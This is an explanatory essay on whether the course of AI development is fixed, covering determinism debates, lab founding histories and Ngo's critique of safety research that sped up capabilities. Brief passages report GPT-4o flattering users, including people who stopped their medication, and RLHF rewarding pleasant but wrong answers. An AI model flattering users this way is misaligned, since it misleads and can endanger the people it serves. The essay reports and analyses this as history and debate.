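# Is the Course of AI Development Fixed, or Can Deliberate Decisions and a Slowdown Change It?

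## What would it mean for the course of AI development to be fixed?

The default trajectory of artificial intelligence (AI) is the course its development takes if nobody makes a special effort to change its speed, direction or safety. In 2026 that course is a fast race between a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, and work on making AI systems safe lags behind work on making them powerful. People who follow the race closely disagree about whether anyone could have prevented it and whether anyone can still change it.

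One answer is that "someone will build it anyway". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy, argue this at length in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of human work or wait for others to start it. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued the opposite in a July 2025 Guardian article subtitled "Technology happens because people make it happen". Lovely accepts that the forces behind AI are strong, but argues that they consist of human choices and that people have redirected such forces before.

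### What exactly might be fixed

The two sides often mean different things by "the course of AI", which covers at least five questions: whether anyone builds very capable AI, who builds it, when, by what technical route, and how safely. Any of these could be fixed while the others remain open.

Most determinists are making a claim about whether powerful AI will be built. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the creation of powerful AI probably became inevitable the moment humanity invented the transistor. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that last weeks, and runs in millions of copies.

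The date is a separate question, which Barnett and colleagues leave partly open by admitting that bans and regulation can delay a technology. They consider delay a loss because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and abundance, but someone who wants more time for safety research would consider it a gain. The stream metaphor gives no reason to prefer either view. One kind of delay is a pause, which is a temporary halt to training more capable models. Another is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Capabilities are whatever an AI system can do, whether or not its makers want it to.

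Barnett and colleagues deny that anyone can choose a technical route in which AI tools assist workers over one in which AI agents replace them. They give the example of cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, so the robots win out. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers that people can practise differential technology development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. The cleaning example does show a pressure towards replacement, but it is much weaker evidence about the order in which different kinds of AI arrive, and Drago's argument only requires that people can change that order.

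The essay *On Inevitability* questions whether AI development can be inevitable when it is so centralised. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted, whereas only America and China are in the AI race. This concentration helps regulators, since a few large companies are easier to find and bind than a few thousand small ones. It is weaker evidence against inevitability, because nobody knows which countries and companies would take the leaders' place if they stopped.

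Amodei treats safety as the least settled part of AI development. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called the technology's progress inexorable but thought people could change the order in which they build things and the way they release them: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Amodei's January 2026 essay goes further, calling it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow the technology, yet it treats humanity's survival as undecided. A person can be certain that very capable AI is coming without knowing whether it will come safely. People also change their minds about which parts are fixed. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slower pace and the heads of rival companies were agreeing, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

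### Overdetermined, contingent, path-dependent

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention in progress, for an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues tell the story to show that inventions turn up quickly once their ingredients exist. The story also illustrates two terms that the argument about AI depends on. An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient to produce it, so that removing one would not change it. The telephone looks overdetermined because Gray was working on nearly the same design as Bell. An outcome is contingent when it depends on events or choices that could realistically have gone otherwise. Bell's patent looks contingent because the order in which the filings were entered that day (Bell's was fifth, Gray's thirty-ninth)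 played some part in who got the credit.

Both labels depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event or choice had been different. Gray's papers make this one easier to judge than most counterfactuals about AI, which lack such documentary evidence.

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to persist because later ones build on them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an effect counts as path-dependent if it could easily not have occurred had history gone differently, however long it lasts. Path dependence allows both sides to be partly right. *The choice transition* divides the forces that shape a civilisation's course into those that humans chose but cannot easily change, those that emerge unchosen from large-scale human interaction, and natural constraints. If the AI race belongs mostly to the first group, then Lovely is right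 that people created it, and Barnett and colleagues may still be right that nobody can undo it.

### Technological determinism and its mechanism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it rather than steering it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to make it useful again by treating it as a family of claims that differ in degree. Determinists give more weight than their critics do to technology's autonomy, meaning how far technical change continues without anyone directing it, and to its power to shape society. A person might believe strongly in one and hardly at all in the other. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, draws on Dafoe to separate a strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic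 and determines social change, from a weak form, in which society pushes back but technical momentum still has more influence.

The opposing school, constructivism, holds that interests, institutions and shared meanings shape what people invent and how they use it. Dafoe thinks each school can be right within limits, and the most prominent limit is scale. Someone watching one laboratory for a year will see budget decisions, quarrels and resignations that could easily have gone differently. Over a century and across many countries, most such events have little lasting effect, and the countries end up with much the same machines.

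Dafoe also offers a theory of why people's initial aims should stop mattering in the long run, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. In this theory, societies and firms try different technologies and ways of organising around them. Some of these make their owners richer or stronger in war, and rivals copy them or lose ground. Eventually the arrangements that survive are the ones competition favours, whatever anybody wanted at the start. The pressure comes entirely from other people, so the theory doesn't require machines to have a will of their own. Dafoe places it within a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also has room for constructivist accounts because things other than armies and markets can do the selecting.

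In this form, determinism holds only if competition is fierce enough to harm those who abstain, the technology offers a large advantage soon, and enough time passes for abstainers to give in or fall behind. Barnett and colleagues rely on much the same conditions. They expect restraint to fail where a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and they attribute the absence of human cloning to the fact that its benefits would take decades to arrive.

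In January 2026, Amodei described the competitive pressure that game theorists model as a race. He argued that if one company stops, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stops, authoritarian countries will carry on, and there is no way to enforce an agreement with them. The claim about enforcement depends on the treaties and inspection methods available at the time, so it could become outdated. Even without an enforceable agreement, Amodei saw room for a "slight moderation", in which democracies deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

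Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The image fits a society deciding alone better than it fits two rivals who will each go through because they expect the other to. Dafoe nevertheless argues that a better understanding of determinism would improve people's ability to shape their technologies. The timescale also matters for AI, because a tendency that appears over a century is poor evidence about whether safety researchers can get two more years, which may be what they need.

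### Inevitability in rival camps

Deterministic reasoning turns up among people who agree on little else about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines a manifesto from each of three camps, looking among other things at how much room it leaves for human action. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to wipe out humanity. Another is by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who speaks for accelerationists, people who want technology to advance as fast as possible. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on behalf of the marginalised communities that AI already harms.

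In its text, MIRI treats catastrophe as virtually certain unless governments create a global "off switch". In his, Andreessen treats prosperity as the natural product of markets and invention, and regulation as an obstruction. DAIR rejects inevitability outright, but Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as expecting AI to deepen existing inequality unless communities resist. They conclude that each camp regards the future as predetermined except where its own remedy would change it.

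"Determinism" seems too strong a word for some of this. "It will happen unless we act" describes the default trajectory and assumes that acting would work. A doctor who warns that an untreated infection will kill the patient is not a fatalist, and MIRI would be unlikely to ask for an off switch if it thought nobody could use one. The comparison is more convincing in its claim that each text recognizes only one way to change the future and dismisses the ways the other camps propose. Because it covers only one document per camp, it cannot show how many people in each camp think this way.

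Governments and companies also describe AI as inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an analysis by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) attributes a similar belief to many leading proponents of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as confident that the company knows how to build AGI. Knowing how to build AGI does not oblige anyone to build it, but the belief that it is inevitable can help make it happen. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail. Similarly, a laboratory that is sure its rivals will continue has a reason to continue too.

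### How frontier AI is made

How far anyone can steer AI development depends partly on what it takes to build these systems. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text, adjusting the values until it predicts well what comes next. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. They also train it by rewarding success on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test.

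AI development takes data for models to learn from, compute (the processing power used to train, test and run them), algorithms (the methods used), and researchers to choose those methods and run experiments. Algorithmic progress means improving the methods so that the same capability takes less compute. If chips sit idle or methods go unapplied, the unused potential builds up into an overhang, which could cause a sudden jump in capability once someone exploits it.

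Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic were among the first to document scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. The simplicity of this recipe supports the determinist view. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap suggests that hardware set the earliest possible date, but we can't infer from it how long the gap would have been if no company had chosen to spend so much on one model.

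Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers shape a model's behaviour during training, look for situations where it breaks down, and try to work out what happens inside the network. One of their tools, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), illustrates the difficulty, because people sometimes give high ratings to answers that are pleasant but wrong. Outsiders can rarely check how well a company does this work. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with access similar to an employee's.

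Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement would relieve the shortage of human researchers, and it could leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

By December 2026, part of that loop is running. AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies, though about four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Methods for aligning these models are still imperfect.

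### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who deny that the course is fixed may mean that AI would have developed in a noticeably different way if identifiable people had decided differently. Evidence for this has to show what would have happened otherwise, and it fails wherever someone else was ready to do the same thing, as Elisha Gray was with the telephone when Alexander Graham Bell patented it.

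They may also mean that the course of AI development can still be changed. This neither follows from the claim that it could have gone differently in the past nor requires it. A company that could once have stayed small may no longer be able to after taking billions from investors. Conversely, a race that nobody could have avoided because there was no way to check on rivals might become avoidable once inspectors can verify what those rivals are doing.

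Defenders of human agency are perhaps also the most likely to assume that we know which way to steer. In January, Amodei wanted the democracies to stay ahead and use their lead for caution. MIRI wants everybody to stop, while Andreessen thinks restraint itself does the harm. Any of them could change the course of AI development and leave the other two convinced that it had changed for the worse. Even people who share a goal can misjudge how to reach it. For example, if only the most careful companies slow down, less careful ones may take the lead.

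## Which decisions produced the conditions AI safety works under today?

In the early 2010s, the people who worried about advanced AI were a small circle of researchers, donors and bloggers. According to a claim that readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten later debated, all of them were trying to avoid a race to build it. Within ten years, people from that circle had helped to found or staff DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies that led the race.

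The fullest account of these decisions is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (August 2026). Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he is partly writing about himself. He argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities and justified it as safety work. He relies on his own memory, conversations with former colleagues, and two books, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, though he disagrees with both in places. There is better evidence about OpenAI's founding, because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024 and the founders' emails came out in court.

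### An alternative to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had already given talks warning about the technology's risks. Some of the company's first funding came through the safety community. The founders met Peter Thiel, their most important early investor, through a conference run by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared AI, also invested. In 2014 the founders sold DeepMind, the leading AGI laboratory, to Google, one of the richest companies in the world. They could have stayed independent, but Google had far more money and computing power than they could have obtained on their own.

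On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the fifty or so best researchers, who would get start-up-style pay while some sort of nonprofit held the technology for the world. Both *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduce the email.

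Altman gave no argument for the forecast, though his whole proposal depended on it. Someone who disliked Google's lead but thought people could stop AI might have put the same energy into stopping it. Altman did have some kind of restraint in mind, because a month later he and Musk were discussing a public letter on regulation. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman advises waiting until the laboratory is under way before releasing the letter, with a message about the constraints the world needs. Musk answered "Agree on all". The two men thus chose to start building before they released the letter, although a letter in 2015 might have achieved nothing, since few politicians had heard of AGI.

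Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company, according to an email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*. The founders knew about the dangers, and a commenter there points out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how AI could end in catastrophe.

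OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Three weeks earlier, Musk had questioned this structure and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it. In a later post about the dispute, OpenAI said that a nonprofit had seemed right at the time but could not attract enough capital. An email in The Tech Emails Files shows Altman asking Musk in February 2016 for $20 million a year for three years. Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that Musk then proposed to take control himself so that OpenAI could catch up with the tech giants. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, shared Musk's fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", but they did not want to give Musk the same power. Musk left in February 2018, and the following year OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. By 2023 Musk had started xAI and was racing Altman to build AI, which both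 men believed might wipe out humanity.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

When OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, few people thought language models would lead to AGI. GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei, who ran the safety team, pushed to scale it up, first to GPT-2 and then to GPT-3. Around that time, Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly the idea that raw compute matters more than clever methods.

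Amodei justified the push largely as a way to help alignment. In 2019 he told Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model that people could give feedback to, one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, a safety colleague, told Mallaby that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Ngo believes that Amodei also wanted to widen OpenAI's lead over China.

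OpenAI could have kept its models small and studied human feedback on those. According to Ngo, Paul Christiano, then the most influential alignment thinker at the company, opposed the scaling internally. Mallaby instead names Christiano, with Amodei and Irving, among those who favoured the "aggressive scaling" that became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Christiano told Ngo years later that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, but Ngo offers no other evidence. A memo from 2018 or 2019 would be stronger evidence than this recollection and could settle the question.

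The 2020 scaling laws paper, with Amodei as its senior author, gave everyone outside OpenAI reason to think that scaling up models would keep improving them. Ngo credits it with alerting academic researchers to the possibility of AGI, and he initially cited it as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to hold anything back. Commenters then told him that OpenAI had kept the paper private for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the accusation, though he still wonders how a paper could come out against the wishes of the person leading the team. OpenAI clearly could have chosen not to publish, since it held the paper back for half a year, but it is still unclear who decided to release it and why.

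Hao calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable" and argues that the race to build enormous models could have started only at OpenAI, because no one else combined billionaire founders, a particular ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks Hao doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough, since computing power gets steadily cheaper and would sooner or later have let others build large language models.

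Emails and interviews can show when somebody made a choice, for example by revealing that Amodei had a colleague who wanted something else, or that Altman thought about regulation before he had a laboratory. But they cannot settle whether a different choice would have changed the course of AI development, because nobody at OpenAI could have known what Google, Meta or a Chinese company would then have done.

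### DeepMind changes course

While OpenAI scaled up text prediction, DeepMind's AGI team was training AIs to control virtual bodies in simulated worlds. The team also worked for a while on a huge game world called Gaia, where agents were meant to develop intelligence by hunting and eating one another, as animals had. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. Hassabis believed language was of limited value without "grounding", a connection to the physical world, and DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2.

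Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. According to Mallaby, he could not reveal that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he could tell his new colleagues that they needed to do better. He reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued against Hassabis that text already contains the knowledge of people who live in the physical world. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF whose methods contributed to Gemini, Google's main AI model.

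DeepMind could have carried on with simulated worlds, which would have left OpenAI without a serious rival in language models for a while longer. People at DeepMind justified the switch on safety grounds, saying that a system that learns from human text seemed less dangerous than one that learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ngo doubts their sincerity, because the same people then applied reinforcement learning to their language models. This seems too harsh, because refining a text predictor with human ratings is very different from evolving a predator in a game world, and someone could reasonably fear only the second.

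### Anthropic

Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Ngo hears its staff give many justifications, sometimes promoting alignment and sometimes beating OpenAI or China. He objects that Amodei's earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 did much to create the rival Anthropic now has to beat.

Anthropic's first paper described a language assistant as "a laboratory for alignment". It argued that researchers had an excuse for working on narrow or theoretical problems when no highly capable general-purpose AI existed, but no longer had one once large language models were available. Ngo replies that such assistants hardly existed either, so Anthropic was inventing the product in order to have something to align. That description is fair, but it is a criticism only if people could have learned how assistants misbehave without building one.

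Anthropic's founders could have worked on safety elsewhere. One commenter on Ngo's essay imagines them starting more independent groups like Redwood Research and METR, which tests what AI models can do, or building up the safety teams at other companies. The commenter thinks about 90% of Anthropic's staff work on capabilities instead. Ngo adds that Amodei at first intended Anthropic not to advance the frontier but never discussed this in public, so outsiders had nothing to hold him to when the company changed course. No employee has publicly resigned over the change.

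### A safety technique that sold products

The pioneers of RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind saw training a model on ratings people made without AI help as a simple first step toward scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check on their own. Around 2018 Christiano proposed building a capable system out of many models that each imitate a person. Irving wanted two AIs to debate in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted AI assistants to help people with their ratings.

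Researchers tried reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on agents in toy environments and then on language models. By 2022 OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT, DeepMind for Sparrow, and Anthropic for its assistant. Methods more ambitious than RLHF mostly never materialized. Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail because reinforcement learning "seemed too easy", but he came to think that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo sees very little in OpenAI's papers that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done differently.

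How much RLHF mattered commercially is still in dispute. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning, having it imitate examples of good dialogue. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Beth Barnes pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model on feedback from its labellers, so it had probably learned to suit their tastes, and Ngo accepted that this could greatly reduce its advantage. Ngo also assumes that the larger model had already had supervised training. OpenAI's own sentence mentions only GPT-3, and if the company meant the model without that training, the result does little to test Christiano's claim.

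*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the period, describes RLHF as the method all the laboratories were using to align their current models, with good results. But the people working on it widely acknowledged that it would probably fail on superhuman models, because humans cannot reliably judge work that is beyond them. Companies had a commercial reason to keep improving RLHF for the models it already worked on. The magazine Reboot makes a related complaint that if "alignment" means doing what the builders want, private companies decide what counts as aligned.

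In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users, approving of absurd business plans and of people who had stopped taking their medication. Safety researchers were alarmed. A post on the newsletter jasmi.news questioned why anyone was surprised, since OpenAI is also a product company and companies want engaging products.

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 project that let a GPT model browse the internet. Someone from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, had argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded colleagues joined the project for that reason. Another OpenAI researcher remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously a poor theory of how to help.

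OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many billions of dollars flowed into AI. Ngo cannot recall what safety case the team made for the launch, but he expects they argued that someone else would do it if OpenAI didn't.

Anthropic already had a usable chatbot, Claude, but held it back for fear of speeding up the AI race, according to a commenter who cites an interview with Amodei. Ngo counts this in Anthropic's favour. The commenter calls it one of the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety but isn't sure it was a good one, because OpenAI went first instead and gained the mass market and the political influence that came with it.

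### Ngo's charge and the replies

Ngo concludes that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He blames a culture he calls "pragmatic alignment". Its members accepted nearly any argument that a piece of work would do good on balance, and they almost never said in public that a colleague was misusing such an argument. Some said that speeding AI up early would use up an overhang and so prevent a sudden jump later. Others said that someone else would do the work anyway, but Ngo points out that in 2022 that person would most likely have been another safety researcher at another of the three companies.

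Ngo argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a process he calls pessimization, should not be trusted with great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them accountable. He expressly does not claim that the acceleration was bad for the world, because judging that would take a kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he says he cannot do reliably. His argument therefore does not depend on knowing what would have happened otherwise, but it also does not show that the world would be safer if these people had not been involved.

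Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that he would have made many of Christiano's choices himself, and that he ought to change course if those choices made things worse. He does not think Ngo has shown that they did. He argues that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so any progress on alignment was going to help sales, and that the acceleration can't be judged without weighing it against the benefits.

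Marks does see benefits. Current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, they reason in text that people can read, and they are somewhat useful for work that nobody can score automatically. He would still begin with RLHF, because a researcher who skips the simple method cannot tell what a more complicated one adds. He concedes that the overhang arguments look bad in retrospect. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of it to luck. Neither can measure how much was luck, and Ngo doubts that people with careers at stake could estimate it honestly.

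Other commenters argued about what the researchers had promised. One pointed out that most of the researchers regarded faster progress as a downside that other benefits could outweigh, so Ngo cannot show that they failed by their own standards without estimating both the downside and the benefits. Another thought this too generous, arguing that people should lose credibility if they set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, mostly advanced capabilities, and then began to talk about getting careful people into power.

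The people most involved have said less. Irving, who later left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute, has written that technical safety work inside companies improves safety and speeds up AI. He thinks the arguments for doing it are correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day". In his retrospective on RLHF, which Ngo finds defensive, Christiano stands by the decision to work on it.

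Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and probably the field's best-known pessimist, praised one of OpenAI's early RLHF papers when it came out, which complicates Ngo's case. He praised it because the researchers had realised that the method would break down under too much pressure and had measured how much it could take. When a commenter brought this up, Ngo came somewhat closer to thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

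Safety researchers also changed the companies they joined. Someone who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy team from 2018 recalls that the company guided its researchers to dismiss existential risk from AI as science-fiction alarmism. It took months of internal lobbying to loosen this rule and make it easier for staff to talk about the danger. The arrival of Irving, whose hiring also brought DeepMind into the language-model race, and of others helped.

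Jan Kulveit wrote that in early 2023 his research group in Prague, which studies the alignment of complex systems, saw that language models lacked a scratchpad to think in and that software built around them could make them better agents. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and Kulveit commented that "credit is mostly not assigned for counterfactuals."

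*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* asks whether safety researchers could have won even if they had tried harder. It reviews the struggles inside OpenAI, including Amodei's departure, the failed attempt to fire Altman and the end of the Superalignment team, and counts only two victories for the safety side: Musk's exit and the campaign that stopped OpenAI from becoming fully for-profit, which needed former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. The essay argues that if a demand needs the support of half a company's staff and only 5% support it, the priority should be recruiting.

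That argument applies better to some of the decisions than to others. Irving could have turned down DeepMind on his own, and Schulman's colleagues could have declined to work on WebGPT, but no single safety researcher could have kept OpenAI a nonprofit.

### The plan of 2024

By 2024 much of the safety community was planning around the race rather than trying to prevent it. Lawrence Chan, who had helped promote tying companies' scaling to safety tests, described the strategy in *Have we already lost?* (April 2026). The first step was to gain time, mainly through companies' voluntary promises to pause if their models showed dangerous capabilities. Developers would then build AI systems strong enough to double or triple research productivity but weak enough to control, and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Chan thinks this last step got the least effort, and that many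 people hoped to "wing it".

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, much as Altman had in 2015, before OpenAI existed. It also assumed that humans had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. The community put a great deal of effort into the plan. People invested heavily in Anthropic, as a place to do research and a way to gain influence. They built tests for dangerous capabilities, developed techniques for aligning or controlling current models, and scoped harder research for AI systems to take over later.

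In the second part of *Have we already lost?* (2026), Chan describes what went wrong. AI companies' voluntary promises seem unlikely to hold. Most companies wrote weaker policies than Anthropic's, xAI has plausibly already broken its own, and Anthropic has loosened its policy, the first of its kind, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. AI progress has also been so fast that Chan cannot rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which leaves less time than the plan needed. None of the ambitious research programmes has had a major success, including mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. The US administration that took office in 2025 explicitly opposes "AI safety".

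Chan is more ambivalent about Anthropic, which he estimates now employs more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If the aim is for Anthropic to win and use its lead to proceed cautiously, that concentration is what success would look like. But it also exposes the whole field to one company's errors and to any bias that profit or status creates in its staff.

Despite all this, Chan answers no to the question in his title. Improvised alignment of current models has gone a fair bit better than he expected, Anthropic may be able to take and keep a lead, and governments outside the United States may have more leverage than he once thought.

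Readers objected that Chan uses the word "community" too broadly. One thought it an exaggeration to say that AI safety barely exists independently of Anthropic, since many other organisations work on it. Another called the strategy "the Constellation Plan", after a Berkeley research centre that houses many safety groups. The same reader added that Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had put much of its effort into trying to preserve alternatives.

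## Would AI have taken much the same course without those decisions?

Sam Altman's plan for a rival to Google, the scaling-up of GPT-2 and the release of ChatGPT changed the course of AI only to the extent that it would have gone differently without them. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, convincing proof that a technology was inevitable would require several replays of history that all ended the same way. People can't replay history, but they can make rough estimates, some of which are much better founded than others.

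### Taking away one cause

We can test whether an outcome was overdetermined by imagining that one of its causes was absent and everything else was the same. We then look for other people who had the means and motive to produce the outcome, and estimate how much later they would have done so and how their version would have differed. If someone else would have done nearly the same thing within months, the cause made little difference.

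The answer can differ between features of the same technology. Elisha Gray would probably have supplied the telephone without Alexander Graham Bell. But Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) recounts that Western Union owned the rights to Gray's invention and fought Bell's company in court until 1879. Bell therefore had much more effect on who controlled telephones than on whether they existed.

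Delay is harder to estimate, but Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* offers a way to do it. Suppose one scientist drops an idea and, each year, somebody else has a probability *p* of publishing it. The chance that nobody has published it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After twenty years, that chance is 54–67% if *p* is 2–3%, and 12% if *p* is 10%.

When several groups are pursuing the same invention, the expected wait for it falls quickly. If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of succeeding per year, the chance that all of them fail for three years is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. But this only holds if the groups are independent. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber after working out how Charles Goodyear had made a sample he obtained, so his success is weak evidence that anyone would have invented the process without Goodyear. DeepMind's first large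 language model is weak evidence for a similar reason, because Geoffrey Irving, who helped start it, had just come from OpenAI.

### Inventions that several people made at once

The classic evidence for inevitability comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, in which the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its ingredients exist, and that no single inventor is necessary. For example, at least six men claimed to be the first to put electric motors on a railway. Given railways and motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010). Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, arguing that almost every significant new technology was invented by independent teams at nearly the same time, and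 that many of the exceptions came from accidents or errors in the laboratory.

Clancy objects that a list like this only proves that simultaneous discovery can happen, since it leaves out discoveries made only once. Studies that count both kinds find much lower rates than the list suggests. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% had already been beaten to the result they were working on, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, more than one team independently modelled about 2.9% of proteins. American patent disputes give a rate of only 0.02%.

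Potter counted differently, taking about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and searching for anyone else who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. He found such efforts for 105 of them, and in 72 cases more than one inventor succeeded or came close. He found no second effort for the other 85.

Important problems attract more people, which is the best explanation for the gap between Potter's figures and Clancy's. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that the loss of almost any individual would leave the main body of scientific knowledge intact but change the smaller lines of work that extend from it.

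People would probably have developed machine intelligence without those decisions. They wanted it long before anyone knew how to build it, and several groups found the main methods. According to Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), researchers invented backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each value in a neural network to reduce its errors, in 1963, then again in 1976 and 1988. In 2004, 2006 and 2010, separate teams published work on running neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for games and film.

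Cheaper computing then let more groups do this work. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. When costs fall like this, the *p* in Clancy's formula rises every year, because more groups can afford the work. If a company had declined to train GPT-3 in 2020, many more groups would have been able to train it a few years later.

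### Increasing returns and the Pólya urn

The economist W. Brian Arthur made the best-known argument on the other side. He used the term "increasing returns" for the way some technologies become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them, because users learn, engineers fix faults and suppliers build compatible parts. When this effect is strong, a technology that gets ahead by luck can stay ahead, even if another would have served people just as well or better.

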